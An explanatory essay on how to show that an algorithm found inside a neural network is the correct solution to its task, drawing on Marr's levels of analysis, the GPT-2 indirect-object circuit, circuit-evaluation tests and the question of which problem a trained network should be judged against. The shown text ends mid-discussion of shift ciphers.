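# How to show that an algorithm found in a neural network is the right solution to its task

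## What is claimed when an algorithm found in a network is called correct?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Because nobody writes down the method the network uses, researchers have to work it out from the trained network. They pick a task the network does well, look for the parts responsible, and try to describe what those parts do as an algorithm.

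A network may carry out exactly the steps that researchers attribute to it even if those steps solve the problem badly, or solve a similar problem with mostly the same answers. So two claims need separate names. The *existence claim* is that a network carries out a particular procedure on particular inputs. The *correctness claim* is that this procedure computes the right function for the network's task, where a function is a rule that assigns one output to each input.

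### Circuits and the experiments behind them

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. Researchers call these lists the residual stream. The text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the stream:

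stream after the layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the multilayer perceptron

An *attention head* moves information between positions. At each position it computes how much weight to give the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of what they hold. A *multilayer perceptron* transforms the numbers at one position at a time. After the last layer, the network converts the stream into an output score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the highest score marks the most likely next token. All the components add to the same stream, so researchers can study their contributions separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as central to the approach.

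A *circuit* is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim produces one behaviour. The textbook example is induction, where many transformers given the sequence A B C A B predict C. In a small two-layer network, two kinds of attention head produce this prediction. A previous-token head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position holding C also records that B came just before. At the second B, an induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the score of the token there, C.

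One way to test the claim is *ablation*, which means replacing the output of the induction head with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs, and running the network again. The effect is the drop in the network's performance, which is often measured by the *logit difference*, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. *Path patching* leaves both heads running and replaces only the signal from the previous-token head to the induction head, using the signal from a different input. If the previous-token head does feed the induction head, the prediction should get worse. Researchers can also disable everything outside the circuit and measure the circuit's *faithfulness*, which is how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour on its own. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation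 in a behaviour.

These experiments compare a network with an altered copy of itself. To compute a logit difference, the experimenter must first decide which token is the correct answer, and no ablation result can justify that decision.

### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from Marr's book *Vision* (1982), which argues that a full understanding of any information-processing device needs three kinds of account.

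The top level is the computational theory, "the level of what the device does and why". It describes the device's performance as a mapping from one kind of information to another, and it has to show the mapping's "appropriateness and adequacy for the task at hand". The middle level, representation and algorithm, specifies the form in which the device holds its input and output and the steps that lead from one to the other. The bottom level is the hardware that physically carries out the steps. The levels constrain one another only loosely, because many algorithms can compute the same function and many kinds of hardware can run the same algorithm.

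Marr thought the top level mattered most and that researchers neglected it. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He made the same criticism of early AI researchers, who had treated a working program as a theory of its task. As a result, the only way to learn whether a program would handle a given case was often to run it, as it is with large neural networks today.

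The computational level has two parts, and the "why" part is often left out. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel complain that philosophers have read the level as just a description of the task, a mathematical function, or a sketch of the mechanism. Their counterexample is stereo vision. To judge depth, the visual system must match each element in the left eye's image with the element in the right eye's image that comes from the same object. Four elements in each image allow sixteen pairings, of which four are correct. Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed a matching function with two conditions: an element may pair with at most one partner, and the offset between partners must vary smoothly almost everywhere.

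A function with those conditions finds the true matches because a point on a surface occupies one place at a time, and because matter comes in cohesive objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth. In a world of spiky objects, the same brain could compute the same function and get the depths wrong. Nothing inside the head would differ between the two worlds, so no one could tell which world the function suits by examining the head.

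Writers who apply the levels to language models disagree about which level circuits belong to. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) lists circuits and activation patching under implementation, while the essay *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* puts most of mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. Neither treats finding a circuit as a computational-level result in itself.

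### Three claims about leap years

An everyday example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a woman decides whether a year is a leap year by checking whether its last two digits form a number divisible by four.

The claim that she follows this procedure is about her, and watching her work or interrupting her halfway could support it. Right answers alone would not, because she might have memorised a list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw this distinction for networks. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps.

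The claim that the procedure picks out exactly the multiples of four is a claim about arithmetic. A hundred is a multiple of four, so the digits before the last two don't affect whether a number is a multiple of four. The proof takes one line and requires no knowledge of the woman.

Whether "is it a multiple of four?" is the right question depends on the calendar. It is right under the Julian calendar, but under the Gregorian calendar, now the civil standard almost everywhere, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Her rule will therefore wrongly give 2100 a 29 February. It is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so testing her on the birth years of everyone now alive would reveal no mistakes.

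The existence claim covers only what she does. The correctness claim depends on both the arithmetic and the calendar, and the problem is with the calendar. The same distinction applies to the induction circuit. Ablation and path patching support the claim that the heads find and copy the token that followed last time. Whether that token is a good prediction depends on the text. It is an excellent guess in a story that keeps repeating a character's full name, but worthless in a table of random digits. Anyone who calls the circuit correct has to say which problem it is being judged on and why earlier continuations are informative about later ones.

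### What the Mechanistic Validity framework requires

The website Mechanistic Validity (no named author, last update listed as 16 May 2026) has the most explicit list of what the stronger claim requires. It offers no new experiments, but sorts existing ones, such as ablation and patching, by what each can support. It also proposes that researchers label every claim with a level of description, using a set of levels that extends Marr's three.

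The labels differ in how much they claim. The weakest identifies only which components take part in a behaviour. Stronger labels describe, in increasing order, the connections between components, the function of each part, the information the network encodes, and the procedure it carries out. The strongest states the function the network computes and why it is the right one. Mechanistic Validity holds that evidence for a weaker claim does not count as evidence for a stronger one unless something further connects the two. The existence claim, that the network carries out a particular procedure, is the second strongest. For this claim, Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode* requires the operation that each step performs, path patching to show that the steps feed one another, and a demonstration that the procedure reproduces the behaviour in isolation. A list of heads in firing order does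 not qualify, since every transformer processes its layers in order.

For the top rung, Mechanistic Validity's *Computational Mode* sets three requirements, all of them mandatory.

The *specification* states the right output for each input. It must be precise enough that a reader who has never heard of transformers could build a lookup table from it. For leap years, the table would list every year with a yes or no beside it. A description such as "the network handles dates" would be too vague to build that table from.

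The *normative account* argues that the specified function is the right one to compute. For language models, the site's standard requires more than naming the task. The account must give a reason to think that the task is a real subproblem of predicting text and identify the features of language that make it separable from the rest. This wording is narrower than Marr's, because many networks learn something other than language, but for those networks too, the argument has to come from the problem. Marr (1976) had already argued in the working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* that the problem determines the nature of a computation and the available hardware determines the mechanisms.

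The *error analysis* looks at which inputs the network gets wrong. These errors should occur where the problem is ambiguous or ill-defined. If the theory predicts a gradual decline in performance in some region, the decline should appear there and nowhere else. By the site's criteria, errors unrelated to the structure of the problem reduce the claim to one about procedure "at best". A proof that the solution is optimal would help but is optional. The site's example of a claim that passes is about a GPT-2 circuit for comparing years.

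Neither high faithfulness on one set of prompts nor a drop in performance after ablation meets these requirements. Treating such results as if they did is what the site calls *level inflation*: reporting evidence for one level of description as a finding about a higher one. For example, researchers call one attention head in GPT-2 small, the ninth in layer nine, a "name mover". It takes part in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* separates three readings of the label: that the behaviour depends on this head, that the head performs a copying step in a larger procedure, or that the head's function is to identify indirect objects. Ablation supports the first reading. The other two need other kinds of evidence, but researchers could use the same label for any of them. Mechanistic Validity's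 *Design Principles* calls level inflation the most common misuse of interpretability evidence, but gives no count to support this.

All of this is an unfinished proposal. One page of Mechanistic Validity calls for a normative account and an error analysis, while elsewhere the site calls for consistent behaviour across prompts and architectures. These requirements differ because networks trained on similar text towards the same objective might well converge on the same shortcut, so agreement among them would show that a solution is common without showing that it is right. The site's verdicts do not quite agree either. Its page *The Five Validity Types* states that no published paper has reached the highest grade, but its *Case Studies* page gives that grade, within a limited scope, to a study of modular addition.

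The field has not agreed on any other standard either. Bugaud observes in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* that no standardised statistical framework exists for validating mechanistic claims, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls on researchers to develop shared guidelines. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions of evaluation: whether importance scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour the components account for, whether findings are stable, whether the components are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. A circuit could do well on all five and still compute the wrong function. The three requirements are still worth using, mainly because they restate Marr's two halves and add a test. Their support comes from Marr's older argument, to which an anonymous website adds little authority.

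### Two ways for errors to fit

The idea that a network's errors should "fit" the right solution has two meanings, which are easy to confuse.

One meaning of "correct" concerns where an algorithm's errors fall. The year 1700 was a leap year in Britain, which still used the Julian calendar, but not in France, which had adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1582. Anyone who answers from the year alone will therefore sometimes be wrong, however good the method. Such inputs make up the *problem boundary*, the cases where the problem is ambiguous, undefined or unsolvable from the information given. The woman's mistake about 2100 falls outside the boundary, because the Gregorian rule gives a definite answer for that year. In the induction task, if the problem is to predict what comes next, the sequence A B C A B D A B lies on the boundary because B has been followed once by C and once by D.

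The other meaning concerns *how large or how frequent* the errors are. A leap year every four years makes the average calendar year 365.25 days long, but the year of the seasons lasts about 365.2422 days. The calendar therefore drifts by about eleven minutes a year, or one day in about 128 years. This *error bound* is small enough for a farmer to rely on the rule for a lifetime, and it does not depend on any ambiguity in the question.

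Let f be the specified function, g the function the network computes, and B the problem boundary. Errors fit in the sense of location if every input with g(x) ≠ f(x) lies in B. They fit in the sense of size if the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) is at most some small ε or, for numerical outputs, if |g(x) − f(x)| never exceeds ε. Neither condition implies the other. A network that errs only on one clear input in a thousand meets the bound ε = 0.001, but its errors lie outside B. If a network instead errs on half of all ambiguous inputs and on no others, its errors all lie in B, but its overall error rate can be high if ambiguous inputs are common.

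Mechanistic Validity uses both meanings. Its formal definition is about the size of errors, since it requires the circuit to approximate the function across the relevant variation, and its error analysis is about their location. Other work leans towards size, such as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025), which gives axioms for a description that *approximately* captures what a network computes. The entry on levels of analysis in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, lists as an open question whether an algorithm must reproduce its function exactly or may approximate it when time and memory are short.

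The test of location is awkward because f may have no value on the boundary, so an "error" there can only be a disagreement with a label that somebody assigned by convention. Researchers therefore have to mark out the boundary before they look at the failures. Otherwise they could reclassify any embarrassing failure as an ambiguous case.

Whether failures look arbitrary also depends on which problem the researcher has in mind. Ku and colleagues describe earlier tests in which GPT-4, a 2023 model, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when the answer was 29. These failures are arbitrary if the problem is counting, because a list of 29 letters is no more ambiguous than a list of 30. They look much less arbitrary if the problem is predicting text, presumably because people write the number 30 more often than 29.

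## What does evidence that a procedure exists leave open?

The standard test case for circuit research comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model supplies the missing last word in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They counted Mary as the right answer. The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object.

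Wang and colleagues generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the recipient above the giver 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They proposed that it does this in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

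### Tracing the circuit back from the output

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the heads responsible, working backwards from the answer. They took the replacement signals from copies of each sentence with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing indicates who receives the drink.

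Wang and colleagues first replaced the signal that each head sends directly to the output. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 mattered most (9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero). These heads, which they called name movers, attend mainly to the recipient's name. To check that the heads copy it, they calculated what each would output if it attended to only one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that these "negative name movers" keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

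The next step back was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John. Patching the signals that determine where they attend identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. These heads read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name. They do this partly by passing on which name is repeated, but mostly by passing on where it first occurred. The four heads depend on heads that attend from the second "John" back to the first, and on induction heads, whose output here points to a position.

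Then Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads did the copying instead. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads in seven classes.

The search covered only attention heads. The multilayer perceptrons stayed on throughout, and GPT-2 small can't do the task if all of them after the first layer are knocked out. The circuit therefore describes how information about names moves around, but not what the perceptrons do to it on the way.

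### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. C∖K is the circuit with a set of components K also knocked out.

The test of *faithfulness* is that

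|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the original 3.56.

*Completeness* deals with spare parts. Imagine a network with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness and miss half of the mechanism. The remedy is to damage the circuit and the model in the same way and see whether they still match. For every set K of components in the circuit,

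|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

There are too many sets to try them all. When Wang and colleagues knocked out random sets, or whole classes of heads, the gaps were small. When they built up K one component at a time to widen the gap, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. So the circuit is missing something that GPT-2 small uses for this task.

*Minimality* guards against padding. For each component v there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a real difference:

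|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

Every head passed, but some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit with no backup or negative heads. It scored better on faithfulness than the full circuit, with a smaller gap of 0.1, even though it left more out. Random knockouts showed that the cruder circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search, which was the hardest test, found equally large gaps in both circuits.

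### What an average score hides

Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as an average over prompts that GPT-2 small nearly always gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) also examined the prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of their 100,000 test prompts. The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, on a scale where 0 is the score with the circuit removed and 1 is the score of the full model. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those the model got wrong.

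Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on all of GPT-2 small's other errors. The circuit follows the three-step algorithm more closely than the model does, so anyone who judged the model by its circuit would overestimate how well it does the task.

Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 missing head-and-position pairs, each a head acting at one place in the sentence. On fresh prompts, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, with hardly any loss elsewhere. The three-step algorithm does not use the object being given, but some of the recovered computation depended on it. When they changed the object to "snack" in the signals reaching the added heads, the right name came back in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

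The score also depends on how the experimenter switches off the outside heads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with values from a single other prompt instead of an average, faithfulness dropped to 0.644 and the share of reproduced errors rose to 40.6 per cent.

Averaging can also merge two mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger and more recent model, the circuit for addition was useless on the box task, with a faithfulness of −0.17. A single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A researcher could not tell from those scores that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

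The same thing may be happening within the recipient task. Half of Wang and colleagues' sentences put the recipient first ("Mary and John ... John gave"), and half put the giver first ("John and Mary ... John gave"). *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups according to the order of the names. When the giver comes first, name mover 9.9 appears to use a feature that the paper describes as "second item in a parallel pair". When the recipient comes first, it relies on vaguer cues about repetition and structure.

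Picking the second of two names is a different step from dropping a repeated name, although both give the same answer whenever the giver comes first. Another language model wrote and graded these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. Some part of GPT-2 small must also detect whether the giver comes first or second, and that may well involve repetition. Even so, the claim that the model uses one simple algorithm for the whole task is harder to defend now than it was in 2022.

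### More than one explanation can pass

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and accept either case.

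Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the directions that interpretability researchers use. Starting from the network, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that did the task perfectly. The neurons in each of these could be read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 consistent ways. Starting from the algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons to match the intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching neurons always led to the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

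Bigger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the disagreement in one way, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a rival explanation. Every one of these explanations describes a procedure that computes "exclusive or", so a researcher could establish that the network gives the right output for all four input pairs without knowing which procedure it uses. Not knowing the procedure becomes a problem for correctness when people use one of these explanations to predict answers on inputs nobody has tried, because functions that fit the same observed behaviour may give different answers there.

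Méloux and colleagues studied toy networks, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2 on the recipient task. They searched for small sets of connections that could do the task with everything else set to zero, and penalised each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the resulting subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, chose the right name every time but had only 96 connections in common. Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one subnetwork, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Removing the penalty made little difference, as 20 of 6,560 connections then appeared in every subnetwork.

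The smallest working subnetwork had three connections and was right 86.7 per cent of the time. It runs from the input through the first perceptron to head 10.7 and on to the output. Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers. With its other inputs at zero, it can't attend to some positions more than others, so it presumably lowers the score of every name once for each time the name occurs. John occurs twice, so Mary would end up with the higher score. This procedure neither identifies a duplicate nor copies a name, yet it gets most answers right.

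Some of this variety comes from using a weak test. Chen and colleagues' main searches only required a circuit to rank the right name above the wrong one. When they used a different search method and required a match with GPT-2's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6 to 34 per cent. A stricter test reduces the variety, but two circuits that overlap by only 34 per cent are still very different.

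Retraining a model can change how many heads carry its answer. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, studied ten training runs of the language model Pythia-160m that differed only in their random starting point. All ten were 91 to 99 per cent accurate on the recipient task. To find which heads carried the answer, they inserted head outputs from a second prompt and checked whether the model switched to that prompt's answer at least nine times in ten. One head was enough in two runs, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the last run, the smallest set they found had five.

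He and colleagues also make such findings more reliable by running interventions until the data favour the claim over every mechanism that would make it false, by a margin fixed in advance. In larger models this settled 220 of 223 claims about circuits. When researchers instead estimated a circuit's success rate from 100 prompts, they accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 per cent of the time. Researchers can therefore get strong statistical support for claims that a small set of heads is *sufficient*, if they run enough interventions.

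### Unstated assumptions

An ablation result supports a causal claim only if certain assumptions hold, and interpretability papers rarely state them. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for patching experiments: the circuit includes every route that produces the behaviour, the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive route, and the measure reflects the property the researcher cares about.

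The recipient circuit has problems on all three counts. The gap of 3.09 shows that it leaves something out. The backup heads show that knocking out heads can change what the remaining ones do. The measure compares only two names, so it doesn't account for any other word the model might have produced.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including that of Wang and colleagues, and found none with a section on such assumptions. In eight of them, a score such as faithfulness fully or partly replaced such a section. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and their follow-up on 30 papers used only titles and abstracts, where nobody would expect a list of assumptions. They are also a little hard on Wang and colleagues, who reported the failed completeness test themselves. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", still fairly summarizes the results on non-uniqueness. Joshi, Mueller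 and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, state the limit more exactly. They say that an ablation establishes what that ablation does on the tested prompts, and that the evidence is usually consistent with a whole class of explanations.

If many explanations fit, researchers can ask whether two networks share an explanation instead of looking for a single correct one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the procedure unchanged, and then compare internal activations. The score is near 1 if a network's activations are no closer to its own variants' than to the other network's, and near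 0 if they are always closer to its own variants'.

Sun and Toneva calibrated the method on six hand-built solutions to one task, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four solutions sort the list and two count duplicates. Scores averaged 0.43 between sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions. On the recipient task, scores averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

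This is useful for applying an explanation of a small model to a large one, but it measures whether two procedures are the same, not whether either is right. All six hand-built solutions are correct, yet most pairs of them score low, and two networks that had learned the same bad shortcut would score high.

### What a perfect score would leave out

Suppose a circuit reproduces every output of the network, including its errors, every knockout affects both in the same way, and every rival explanation has been ruled out. The evidence that the procedure exists in the network would then be about as strong as experiments could make it, but it would not support the claim that the procedure is the right solution to the task.

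A network that named the giver every time, and so was always wrong, could still have a perfectly faithful, complete and minimal circuit. F is the score for the recipient minus the score for the repeated name. If Wang and colleagues had treated the repeated name as the right answer, every value of F would have changed sign, and the model's logit difference would have been −3.56. Faithfulness, completeness and minimality would have stayed the same, because each is the absolute difference between two values of F.

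The idea that Mary is the right answer came from the templates. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an algorithm that people can understand. Those are good reasons to study it, but they don't establish that a predictor of English text should leave out the repeated name.

The problem is also not obviously a choice between two names. GPT-2 small assigned the recipient's name an average probability of 49 per cent. A logit difference of 3.56 makes that name about 35 times as likely as the giver's, so nearly all of the remaining probability must go to words that are neither name. Many of those words may be sensible, since John could have given the drink to the barman. And if both names occur twice, the three-step rule has no name left to output. Whether the rule is then defective or the sentence has no definite answer depends on what the problem is.

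## How is the right problem identified?

Marr uses a supermarket cash register to show how to identify the problem a system solves. He asks why the register adds prices rather than, say, multiplying them. Nobody could find out by opening the machine, because the answer depends on what shoppers would accept as a fair bill.

### The cash register

Marr lists four conditions that any fair way of combining prices has to meet. Each corresponds to a property of addition.

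1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something alone. (Adding zero changes nothing.)
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference. (3 + 4 = 4 + 3.)
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile makes no difference. (Addition can group numbers in any way.)
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall. (Every number has a negative that cancels it.)

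Multiplication breaks the first condition, since a £3 item bought with nothing else would cost 3 × 0 = £0. Charging only for the most expensive item meets the first three conditions for ordinary prices but breaks the fourth, because a customer who bought and then returned a £3 item would still owe £3.

The four conditions don't quite define addition, although Marr calls it a theorem that they do. Suppose a shop cubes every price, adds the cubes and charges the cube root of the result. An item priced at zero doesn't change the bill, and the order of the goods doesn't matter. Grouping doesn't matter either, because cubing a subtotal undoes its cube root. A £3 refund counts as −27 and cancels the +27 from the purchase. Every condition holds, yet a £3 item and a £4 item together cost the cube root of 27 + 64 = 91, or about £4.50.

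One more condition closes the gap: making an item a penny dearer must add a penny to the bill. Write a∘b for the combined price, in pence, of items costing a and b. Then

a∘0 = a (buying nothing adds nothing)

a∘(b + 1) = (a∘b) + 1 (a penny more adds a penny)

If we raise the second price from zero, one penny at a time, we get a∘1 = a + 1, then a∘2 = a + 2, and eventually a∘b = a + b. Lowering it from zero in the same way covers refunds, so addition is the only operation that fits.

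With that repair, the argument separates what the register computes from why, as Marr wanted, and its constraints leave only one function. Anyone writing a specification for a network could make the same mistake, since a list of reasonable constraints can look complete and still allow a wrong function, such as one that undercharges by more than a third.

Ku and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, so a researcher can tell that a model is wrong without knowing the true probability of either. GPT-4's judgements about related events systematically broke rules of this kind. Passing such a test would not show that a model's probabilities are correct, because a forecaster who gives rain a 50 per cent chance every day would also pass.

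### Why early vision should find edges

Marr made the same kind of argument about the first stages of vision. In his account, the visual system takes the pattern of light intensities on the retina, blurs it slightly, and computes its second derivative, which is how fast the rate of change is changing. It then marks where this value crosses zero. For example, in a row of intensities 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, the differences between neighbours are 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, and the differences between those are 10, 10, −10, −10. The sign flips between the 20 and the 40, where the light changes fastest.

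So far the function is only arithmetic. Marr wrote that "We have no right to call these edges", but he didn't say what gives us that right. A reason to call them edges has to come from the scene. The light that surfaces reflect often changes sharply where one object ends and another begins, but it also changes sharply at the edge of a shadow, where no object need end. The function is therefore right for finding sharp changes in light, but only a good guide to where objects end.

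For Shagrir and Bechtel, the purpose of the "why" half is to make this link to the environment. The philosopher Frances Egan, whose reading they dispute, thinks the theory describes only a mathematical function, in this case a filter. Whether the filter's inputs stand for light makes no difference to the theory, and talk of edges is a "gloss" that people add afterwards. Egan is right that it would be the same filter if it processed sound. But a function can be right or wrong only for a particular environment, so Egan's reading leaves out something that any claim of correctness depends on.

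An account can also drop the "why" question less openly. In *The Limits of Mechanistic Explanation in Neurocognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi insist that the computational level answers both "what" and "why". But for adding numbers, they explain why the computation is appropriate by saying that the algorithm is faithful to the rules of addition. That would show that a cash register adds correctly, but not that it ought to add.

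*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) gives a clearer biological example than edges. A network in the brainstem receives signals about how fast the eye is moving and produces signals about where it should point. It does this by integrating, or adding up, velocity over time. An eye that turns at 20 degrees per second for a tenth of a second has turned 2 degrees, whatever happens in the brain. Integration is therefore the right function, and almost any other would leave the eye pointing the wrong way. Researchers also used this physical relation between velocity and position to work out what the network was computing.

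Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic in expecting such facts always to be apparent. They also distinguish Marr from researchers who build Bayesian models of thought, which describe how an ideal reasoner would update beliefs on new evidence. Marr wanted to identify the function a system actually computes, while the Bayesians want to identify the function it *should* compute and assume that the real system comes close. To claim that a network's algorithm is correct, one needs to identify both functions and give evidence that they match.

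### Four sources of the standard

Engineers build a cash register for one job, and anatomy more or less fixes the job of the eye-movement network. A trained network is harder to judge, because there are at least four places to look for what it should compute:

- **The designer's intended task**, which is what the people who built the network wanted it to do.
- **The training objective**, which is the score that training improves.
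- **The structure of the data**, meaning the regularities in the examples and the processes that produced them.
- **The user's purpose**, which may be something the designer never thought of.

*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) describes a dispute that comes from confusing a network's training objective with what neural networks can represent. DQN is a program that learned to play Atari video games from their scores. Critics complained that it didn't really know what a ball or a paddle was. But its objective was to get a high score, not to know about objects. A system that understands objects may need a different objective, and that criticism is separate from the claim that neural networks can't represent objects well.

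An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A hospital trains a network to predict how many days a patient will stay, and training penalises the square of each error. The records contain five past patients with the same details as today's patient. Four of them recovered and went home after 2, 2, 3 and 3 days. The fifth recovered after 3 days but then waited 12 more for a place in a care home. The network predicts 5 days.

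| Standard | What it asks for | Best answer | Is 5 right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The smallest total squared error on the records | 5, the average of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 15 | Yes |
| Designer's intended task | How long the patient will need treatment | 2 or 3 | No |
| Structure of the data | The pattern behind the stays | 2 or 3 for most patients, far longer for those who must wait | No |
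| Purpose of a manager planning beds | Bed-days per patient over many patients | 5 | Yes |
| Purpose of a relative offering a lift home | The likeliest day to come | Day 2 or 3 | No |

The network is the same in every row. Determining the answer requires both the objective and the data. If training had penalised the absolute size of each error, for example, the best prediction from the same records would have been 3. The same kind of conflict arises when GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1732 to 17", where any later year is possible but some are much more likely than others.

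The right standard depends on what the claim is for. Ku and colleagues take the training objective as the problem a language model solves, because people wrote it down and understand it better than they understand the model's behaviour. That makes sense for explaining how a network came to contain an algorithm, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to rely on the network. As *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) points out, training on prediction can be expected to give good results only on average and on inputs close to the training data, whereas one wrong step ruins a deduction.

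Most current language models also have more than one training objective. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good answers. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small networks that learned to multiply from a mixture of examples, some with full working and others with only the answer. After prediction training, the networks reproduced this mixture, answering correctly when they wrote out the working and guessing when they didn't. If a quarter of the examples include working, a network that matches the mixture will get about a quarter of its answers right. Leaving out the working three times in four is correct by the prediction objective, even though it makes most of the answers wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the networks' answers grew longer and their accuracy rose quickly.

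### Errors that the training objective predicts

One reason to take the training objective seriously is that it predicts mistakes we wouldn't expect from the task alone. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) worked out what mistakes to expect from a system that had mainly learned to predict the next word of Internet text. They then tested for these mistakes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the leading model of the time.

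The main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding means moving every letter back by the same number of places. The method is the same for every shift and every message, so nothing in the task suggests that a shift of 2 should be harder than a shift of 3.

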